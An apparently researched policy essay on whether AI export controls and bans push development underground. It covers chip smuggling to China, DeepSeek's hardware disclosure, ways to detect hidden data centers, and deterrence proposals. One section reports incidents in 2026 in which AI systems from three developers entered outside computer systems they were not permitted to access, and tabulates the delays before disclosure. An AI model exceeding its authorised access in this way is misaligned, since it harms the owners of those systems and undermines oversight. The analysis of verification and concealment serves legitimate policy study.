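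The smuggled share of China's computing power depends on what the total includes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a supply-based estimate with a demand-based one, and both come to 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is closer to a quarter of that total than a third. The supply-based estimate includes Western computing power that Chinese companies use through the cloud, which smuggling estimates leave out.

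### What developers did when the rules tightened

If the underground argument is right, tighter controls should lead to more smuggling, and there is some evidence that they did. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20. Epoch AI, which uses that investigation, gives a median estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in all of 2025, three times its estimate of 159,000 for 2024.

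Much of that increase comes from better chips. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, but many of the later ones were from Nvidia's newer, far more powerful Blackwell generation. Epoch AI also assumed that the largest sellers could handle more chips during the H20 restrictions, so part of the rise comes from that assumption. The newspaper investigation is therefore better evidence that the restrictions encouraged smuggling than Epoch AI's model is.

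Chinese developers also had legal ways to get computing power. An Epoch AI analysis cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them weakened to stay within the rules. By CNAS's median estimate, legal chips outnumbered smuggled ones by about seven to one that year, though the smuggled ones were usually better.

Renting computing power abroad was generally legal too. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a November 2026 letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited news reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. This resembles the relocation that Belrose expected under a pause. A company that can rent what it needs from a foreign data center has little reason to build a secret one.

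The US government has now moved to close this route. Under a rule announced on November 16, 2026, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to data centers that they know will serve companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers already providing a lot of computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license. Their Chinese customers may respond by smuggling more chips, buying more Chinese ones or training smaller models, but it is too early to tell which. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires something like the identity checks banks make on customers. A rule that makes suppliers check who owns their customers may therefore reveal more about Chinese AI projects, or push some of them towards suppliers that don't check.

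### Penalties that fall on the sellers

The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. In the best-known case, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026, including a co-founder, but did not charge the company. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, no court has established the wider allegations.

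According to Epoch AI, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and the indictment specifically traces $510 million of that to China, over two months in 2025. Press accounts often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the servers reached China.

Other cases are smaller but involve people close to the chipmakers or to the Chinese state. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an indictment accusing the owner of a California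 company of selling restricted servers to the Chinese government.

The defendants in these cases are mostly sellers and middlemen, so the penalty in the hide-or-quit condition falls mainly on them rather than on developers. A Chinese developer that uses smuggled chips risks little more than losing a supplier. A ban that could send a company's directors to prison would put much more pressure on them, so the scale of chip smuggling is a poor guide to how many developers would defy such a ban.

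Enforcement has also been weak for reasons a government could change. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press, more than double what the responsible Commerce Department bureau spent in a year on enforcing export controls.

Even when investigators find a suspect, they can take years to act. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. The US government did not publicly describe the investigation until November 2026, after a week of heavy press attention, and it has announced no charges. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, the people using them have had all that time to train models.

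### What DeepSeek says about its chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. The H800 was one of the weakened chips Nvidia made for China. There is no equally clear account of which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in preview in April 2026.

Two months before the release, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, which the controls bar from China, and probably kept them at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that the American government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips. The official also expected the company to credit Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from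 US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. The official spoke anonymously and gave no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond.

After the release, Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware also reported that V4 avoided American hardware. But the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei claimed a role in only part of the training of Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports testing one component on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which shows that the company had access to both but not which it used for training.

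Chinese developers are more open about their hardware when it is Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a group that further trained the larger V4 model. The Shenzhen city government announced that the group had used at least 1,000 Huawei chips. Developers have reason to publicize chips that show China's independence and to keep quiet about chips that might get a supplier arrested.

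DeepSeek is much more open about the model itself. It published the design, put the finished model online for anyone to download, and stated how much text it had used for training. An outsider can therefore estimate the training compute without knowing anything about the chips. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) at work on each piece of text by the number of pieces, or tokens, and then by six. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so

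6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that PauseAI has proposed for a treaty, and later training would add to the total. The estimate depends on DeepSeek having reported its figures honestly, but it shows that a developer can hide its hardware and still reveal the approximate scale of its work.

### Less capability, less disclosure or less care

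The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would have had without them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had around 9 percent of the world total. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips openly. How many more they would have bought is uncertain, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to favor domestic chips. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 after the United States had allowed sales again.

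The effect of the controls on capability is harder to see. DeepSeek itself estimates that V4's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best models American companies had released, which leaves out any unreleased ones. That lag is small for a developer with a severe shortage of chips, but it doesn't measure the effect of the controls. Without them, DeepSeek might have matched its rivals, or it might still have lagged for other reasons.

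Chip scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. When DeepSeek's V4 handles a very long text, it needs about a quarter as much computation for each new token as the previous version did. Companies with plenty of chips want to save money too, so DeepSeek might have made the same improvement anyway. Controls may also encourage Chinese chipmakers to catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from doing so. If they were right, controls reduce China's computing power now but leave other countries with less leverage over China later.

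DeepSeek appears to have disclosed less about its hardware as the controls tightened, and the controls gave it a motive. But developers that face no chip controls have also become less open. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers rate mostly American companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The researchers changed some of the questions between editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Even so, the decline gives reason to doubt that DeepSeek would have kept disclosing its hardware without the controls.

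The public record contains little information about how careful developers were. The smuggling estimates count chips and the prosecutions concern sales, so neither shows how thoroughly a developer tested its models, how many people worked on safety or how often something went wrong. A shortage of chips could lead a developer to cut safety testing, since tests compete with training for the same machines. It could also give staff more time to study each model before training a larger one. Without records from inside the companies, there is no evidence that the controls made Chinese developers less careful, and no good evidence that they didn't.

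### How quickly open developers reported incidents

The argument that suppression drives programs underground compares hidden projects with open ones, so it matters how much outsiders learn about the open ones. In 2026, AI systems from three American developers gained access to outside computer systems that they should not have entered. In each case, outsiders heard of it only months later.

| Developer | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Delay |
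|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breaches from April | July 30, when the company disclosed them | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | Breaches from May | September, when the company confirmed a press report | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI | June 18, access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | September 10, when the company reported it to the government | 12 weeks |

At least six weeks passed before OpenAI itself learned of the Medicare incident in August, so concealment does not explain all of the delay. The company then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A hidden project might be just as slow to notice such an incident, and would have strong reasons not to report it.

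Google's case is the least encouraging because the company confirmed the breaches only after journalists reported them, and it might otherwise have taken longer or said nothing. Three to five months is still far shorter than the 13 years it took officials to admit even part of the truth about the Sverdlovsk leak. But outsiders know only of the incidents that companies noticed and somebody revealed, so the average delay for all incidents, including undisclosed ones, must be longer than the table shows.

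Outsiders also see little of the models that developers use internally but have not released. Such a model can cause harm before the public knows it exists, since staff may give it access to the company's own systems or test it on tasks that involve the internet. Unreleased models also make it hard for developers to judge their rivals' progress. DeepSeek's estimate that it is three to six months behind cannot account for whatever OpenAI or Google is running in private. This is the unseen lead in Fudenberg and Koh's second model. Without evaluators inside the company, outsiders can know almost as little about a declared project's latest system as about a hidden project's.

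### Investigations, hearings, protests and pauses

Openness did let outsiders respond. After the incidents of 2026, independent investigators examined what AI agents had done, legislators held hearings, and developers announced pauses in training. Employees also protested publicly, whereas Biopreparat's scientists had no comparable way to object. All of these responses depended on people knowing which company was responsible.

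Investigators can also learn about a secretive developer from an open supplier. In January 2026, the chairman of the House committee on China wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help to use its H800 chips well. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he drew on records of the two companies' work together. Congress has no power over DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, but it can question Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips.

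These responses all came after something had gone wrong. The announced pauses are the most relevant to the argument that suppression drives programs underground, since they show that developers will sometimes stop work under pressure without a ban. But outsiders can't easily verify a pause, and the developer usually decides when to resume. Public anger and the prospect of regulation may also have influenced the companies. If so, their voluntary actions were partly a response to the threat of coercion.

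### Too few companies to isolate a cause

Chip controls began in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT changed the industry. Funding, secrecy and competition then increased in both the United States and China. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it has no record from before the controls, and its case cannot show what they changed.

Comparing Chinese with American developers does not solve the problem, because the two groups differ in their laws, governments and customers as well as in their access to chips. Even their incident records would be difficult to compare. If a Chinese developer reported fewer breaches than OpenAI, its systems might be safer or less capable of breaking into anything, or its managers might not be looking for breaches.

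Having so few companies to compare would be a serious limitation even if they were otherwise alike. Suppose three developers were under controls and three were not, and disclosure fell at all three in the first group and at none in the second. If the controls had no effect and three of the six had become more secretive at random, the chance of this result would still be 1 in 20. If one of the developers without controls had also become more secretive, the chance that all three under controls would be among the four rises to 1 in 5. The actual evidence is weaker than in either example, because the public knows most about a single Chinese company, and accounts of what it did with its chips contradict one another.

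## How visible a hidden AI project would be

A developer can decline to name its chips, as DeepSeek did with V4, but it still needs a building, electricity, cooling equipment and people who know how to use the chips. Any of these can reveal a hidden project, and how easily depends mainly on the project's size.

### One training run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the threshold that PauseAI has proposed. It has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage. The run takes

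5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws 140 MW the whole time. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates a gigawatt with the demand of around a million American homes, so this site would use as much electricity as 140,000 of them.

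Companies already run sites this large in the open. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data center in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment, at a capital cost of about $9 billion. At the same cost per chip, the site in the example would cost about $4.5 billion, which many governments could afford but is far beyond the means of a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

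A developer with fewer chips would be harder to notice but much slower. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost four years.

### Who bought the chips

Sales records are the best starting point for a search, because AI chips come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners.

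Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is ten times the number in the example, so sales records alone could not rule out a project of the example's size. But a million untraced chips are unlikely to be in one place. By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips alone would account for several hundred thousand, and smugglers sell to many customers. Other untraced chips may belong to small cloud companies that nobody has asked about them.

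A chip sales record identifies the buyer but may not show where the chips are now. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centers also need many other specialized components, so the suppliers' public statements and private documents could expose an undeclared site. But a bank or an ordinary cloud company would order much of the same equipment.

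Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If inspectors succeeded, a hidden project could use only the chips it already had when the agreement began.

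### Power and heat

A training site draws almost the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop. Utility records can show this pattern, but cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories have it too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. The largest can draw 500 MW, more than three times as much as the example site.

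Investigators could still check every large user individually. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70 percent confidence, that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. A search for users as small as 0.1 MW would have to cover millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, so power records are much more useful to a government enforcing a ban at home than to a foreign rival.

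Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this equipment becomes harder to spot as a site gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Usual cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Other large data centers |
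| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore gives an analyst good reason to look more closely.

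Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no effort to hide them. Below that, detection becomes much harder. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and they acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

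Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but they don't give a probability and describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain.

### Buildings seen from above

Epoch AI has the most public experience of finding large AI sites. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but seldom has all three. Building permits often give the address and the number of generators.

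Analysts sometimes find sites they were not looking for. Epoch AI's researchers were searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data center when they found an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one. In Mississippi, they knew from a news report only which county some Amazon data centers were in. They located them by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

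At its launch in late 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By November 6, 2026, it covered an estimated 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. This coverage is a poor measure of how many hidden projects outsiders would find. Most of the missing sites are not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centers and started with the United States. But its searches usually begin with a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, and a hidden project would try to stay out of all three.

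Satellites are better at watching a known site than at finding a new one. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free, low-resolution image from October 14, 2024 shows the outline of the site a day before the builder, Khazna, announced that work had begun. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken earlier that month shows workers had not finished the foundations.

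The Ajman images exposed an exaggeration because the analyst already knew where to look. FAS considers such images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, partly because the public can get old images more easily than new ones. Governments with their own satellites have less trouble getting recent images, but they would still have to tell data centers from warehouses, which are also huge and flat-roofed. A large hall surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

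Outsiders have a long time to notice a new site. FAS puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18 to 30 months. For the largest sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Even the shortest construction time is more than twice as long as the training run in the example.

Once a site is complete, outsiders can estimate its power but can't tell what the chips are doing. In 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips. Epoch AI partly gets around this by counting the fans on cooling equipment. It says its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site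 in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

### Staff, informers and intercepted messages

People can reveal a project even if it has no unusual building. Scher and Thiergart discuss spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials. They rate these methods as highly feasible and think governments could have them ready in less than a year. These judgments are about how easy the methods are to set up, not how likely they are to find anything.

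The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that an AI company could keep a very rapid advance secret. One is that a leak becomes more likely as more people know about the work and as what they know becomes more important. If each informed person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one exposure in three years is 45 percent with 200 such people and 6 percent with 20. The true rate could be much lower, particularly where informers face prison or worse. Biopreparat, for example, operated for 16 years before Pasechnik defected.

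Investigators can also track where AI researchers go to work. If a dozen specialists in training large models left for an employer that nobody could identify, a rival government would have reason to investigate. The departures wouldn't prove that a hidden project existed, because new companies often keep their plans private and a legal military program would recruit the same people. Smaller projects are harder to detect this way because they need fewer staff.

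Informers can be wrong or dishonest too. The false story about Iraq's mobile laboratories came from a single defector, and an employee with a grudge could invent a secret training run just as easily. A tip is most useful when it gives a location that inspectors or satellites can check. Whistleblowers can also help identify small sites, which are hard to detect by their power use and heat, because someone who works there may know what the computers are for.

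Intelligence agencies might learn about a project by intercepting messages or breaking into computer systems. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating on AI developers, data centers and chipmakers. An intercepted discussion of the training itself could be strong evidence, but an order for servers would look much the same whatever the servers were for. Koopmanschap and Barten give no minimum site size for this method but expect it to be less reliable for smaller sites. Outsiders can't judge its reliability well because agencies don't publish what they can intercept. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also lists the objection that foreign agencies, particularly China's, would probably discover such an advance anyway.

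### More visible than germs, less measurable than uranium

A biological laboratory can be small, and even a large one may look like a vaccine plant. Inspectors cannot tell whether it is making weapons from the quantity of organisms they find, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock. An AI project with 100,000 chips would be much easier to see than most of Biopreparat's institutes, but one with 1,000 chips could fit in a building as ordinary as theirs.

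Nuclear material is easier to check because inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment and find traces of it on surfaces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits the IAEA, national satellites and intercepted communications with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. Iraq's enrichment program in the 1980s predated both that period and the reforms the program prompted.

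Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, so inspectors can count them. But chips give off no radiation that could help inspectors find them, and they leave no residue behind after someone moves them. A finished model is even harder to account for because it is a computer file, and copying it leaves the original in place.

An inspector can measure the difference between reactor fuel and uranium enriched to 90 percent, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has spent the year answering customers' questions. Declared data centers are therefore a separate problem, because they could train forbidden models without leaving evidence in the chips.

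### Forbidden work at a declared site

Google's data center in Omaha has about twice as much computing power as the site in the example. It could finish the run in about 73 days if all its chips could work on it together at the same speed per H100-equivalent, which is a generous assumption because the site has several types of chip. Nobody would have to build anything, and the site's power use and cooling need not look unusual from outside. Even now, Epoch AI can only speculate that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses the site.

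Satellite images of an operating data center show little current activity except parked vehicles, according to FAS. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The turbines were visible because they stood outdoors, but no aerial photograph could have shown whether xAI was training a forbidden model inside.

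To check that, inspectors need access to the building or to instruments in it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system of tamper-resistant cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the owner's declared work. If inspectors remained unsure, they could have the chips turned off and check that the chips stayed off. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the IAEA's practice of verifying a facility's design, which could help ensure that a declared data center had no secret room with more chips.

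Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient, although parts of it are unfinished. They expect it to keep working as dangerous training needs fewer chips, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. Their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and political objections. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that these objections could be decisive, since the monitoring instruments might also expose trade secrets or military work.

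Other studies also favor monitoring chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts verification through computing power among the most promising approaches, though CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* notes that this is the view of independent scientists, not an official UN position. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) focuses on detecting unauthorized development of AI systems and leaves their unauthorized use for later research. An agreement might need ways to detect both, because someone could secretly use a legally trained model for forbidden work.

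Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including those by Wasil, Baker, Scher and their colleagues. They found that the proposals gave more attention to controlling declared sites than to finding undeclared ones, and that none assessed whether its methods would still work as the number of chips needed fell.

### When the same result needs fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose these improvements cut the computation needed to a third each year. After three years, training an equally capable model in the same 145 days would take about 3,700 chips and 5 MW, instead of 100,000 chips and 140 MW. A 140 MW site is well above the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work, but a 5 MW site is well below it.

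The threefold rate is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after three years | Power after three years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12,500 | 17.5 MW | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 5.2 MW | 2.1 |
| 5 times | 800 | 1.1 MW | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 100 | 0.14 MW | 1.0 |

At the slowest rate in the table, satellites would probably still be useful after three years, but at the fastest rate, the chips would fit in a shipping container. A government that relied on finding large buildings could therefore have anywhere from one year to more than three before its method failed.

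Better chips would reduce the power further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would cut the 5.2 MW to about 1.3 MW over three years. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha implies a similar rate, with power per H100-equivalent falling from about 1.2 kW in 2026 to 0.44 kW in 2028. But a hidden project would benefit only if it could get the new chips. If inspectors tracked every chip that left a factory, the project would have to rely on better methods and its old hardware.

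Better methods could make those old chips dangerous years after an agreement began. A hidden stock of 3,700 chips would need more than ten years for the original run. If methods improved threefold each year, the same stock could produce the same result in 145 days after three years of progress. An inventory that was good enough when governments signed the agreement might therefore become inadequate, even if nobody hid another chip. The rate of improvement would depend partly on whether other developers kept publishing their methods.

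Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, and none of these figures is an estimate of it. If it needed far more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden project would remain visible for longer. But some proposed limits are much lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could exceed in about a month. Satellites already seem unreliable for detecting a site that small.

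### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how many existing chips the United States and China could find if they agreed to control AI together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the group's plan, puts the figure at 98.5 percent. A commenter on the forum post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the more detailed estimate, which is that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 98.5 percent figure seems to reflect the pessimistic end of that range.

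The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that members of the group had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain. Unambiguous evidence is also a high standard. Even without it, the United States might strongly suspect a diversion and ask for an inspection.

A small percentage of a large stock can still be a lot of computing power. If the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count were all as fast as H100s, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The run in the example would take two years on the smaller number and just over seven weeks on the larger. The AI Futures Project is less worried about speed and, according to *Introducing Plan A*, calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain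 a decisive advantage.

These estimates concern how much a government could hide, not how soon others would find it. The chance of finding a project in time depends heavily on how long outsiders have to search. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a one-in-three chance of timely discovery was enough to deter cheating. Suppose building a new site takes two years, the training run takes another 145 days, and outsiders have the same chance of discovering the project each year. They would then need a yearly chance of about 16 percent to have a one-in-three chance of finding it before the run ends.

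If the developer instead used an existing data center, outsiders would have only the 145 days of training to discover the run. A 16 percent yearly chance of detection would then give them a 7 percent chance of discovering it before it ended. To reach one in three, they would need a yearly chance of about 64 percent. Satellites could hardly provide that, because the building would look the same as before, so inspectors would need instruments in the data center or a staff member willing to talk.

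## Proposals to stop AI developers and what they do about hiding

Finding a hidden project helps only if somebody acts on it, and developers are less likely to hide if they gain something by staying in the open. Proposals for stopping AI developers differ widely in how they handle these two problems. The draft agreement in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Approach | Who coerces whom | What a developer gains by declaring itself | What happens to one caught hiding | What happens if nobody finds it |
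|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Rival states coerce one another | Harmless data centers may escape attack | Cyberattacks or, at worst, bombing | One state may get superintelligence alone |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Governments coerce their own companies and states that stay out | Owners keep their chips for permitted work | Inspection, then sanctions or a forced shutdown | Limits on chips and research slow it down |
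| Voluntary pledges | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Trust, and perhaps lighter regulation | No legal penalty | It carries on as before |
| Policing by the first successful developer | The owner of a safe advanced AI coerces everyone else | Whatever the owner offers | Whatever the owner decides | The owner's AI may limit the damage |

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone. They expect states to sabotage any project that comes too close, and think this threat will deter them all. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and could escalate to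 covert tampering, then open cyberattacks, and finally bombing data centers.

Such a policy seems to encourage hiding, because a visible project is an easy target. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can also use the threat of attack to demand inspections. A government that admits inspectors can show that a data center only serves customers, which keeps it off the target list. Eventually, they suggest, AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies. That might solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn too much.

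They also argue that protecting a large project is impractical. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so a two-year job would last six to ten years. The cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

This is a better argument against hardening a project than against hiding one. Burying a data center doesn't hide it if everyone knows about it, and a hidden project might occupy an ordinary building. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence supports this only for large ones. Better training methods would also let later projects use smaller data centers.

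Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the standoff would hold. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers might also conceal their data centers or spread the work over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could instead harden its projects, make their progress difficult for China to judge, and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without clear rules. A government that followed it would be responding to coercion with secrecy, much as the underground argument predicts.

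Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, expects both sides to use extreme secrecy and perhaps disinformation that understates their progress. A state can also misread evidence that its rival has not faked. A rival that stockpiles chips may be planning a national cloud service, and DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed comparatively little hardware. Arnold fears that a state would miss a real threat or attack a harmless site.

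Harmless sites could easily make up most of the targets. Suppose a rival watches 20 data centers, one of which is used for forbidden work, and its analysts judge each site correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that the United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan by mistake, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

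Another criticism is that the penalty is too small. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, who point out that a state that halts its program loses about as much as a state whose program a rival destroys. In the hide-or-quit condition, L is then close to zero, and continuing is better than quitting, however likely discovery is. The owner does stand to lose the money it has spent, but if a project costs 30 and success in secret is worth 60, it is worth starting as long as the chance of sabotage is below one half. To deter more than that, the saboteur must threaten something besides the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

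Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help even against a state that refuses to stop. The state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and by protecting its project it reveals its hostile intentions. But if the project stays hidden, others can't see the protection and learn nothing from it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that danger.

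Hendrycks and Khoja compare their policy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison is apt, but it also reveals a drawback of using force. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Bombing a data center could create a similar problem, since the owner might have copied the models elsewhere beforehand.

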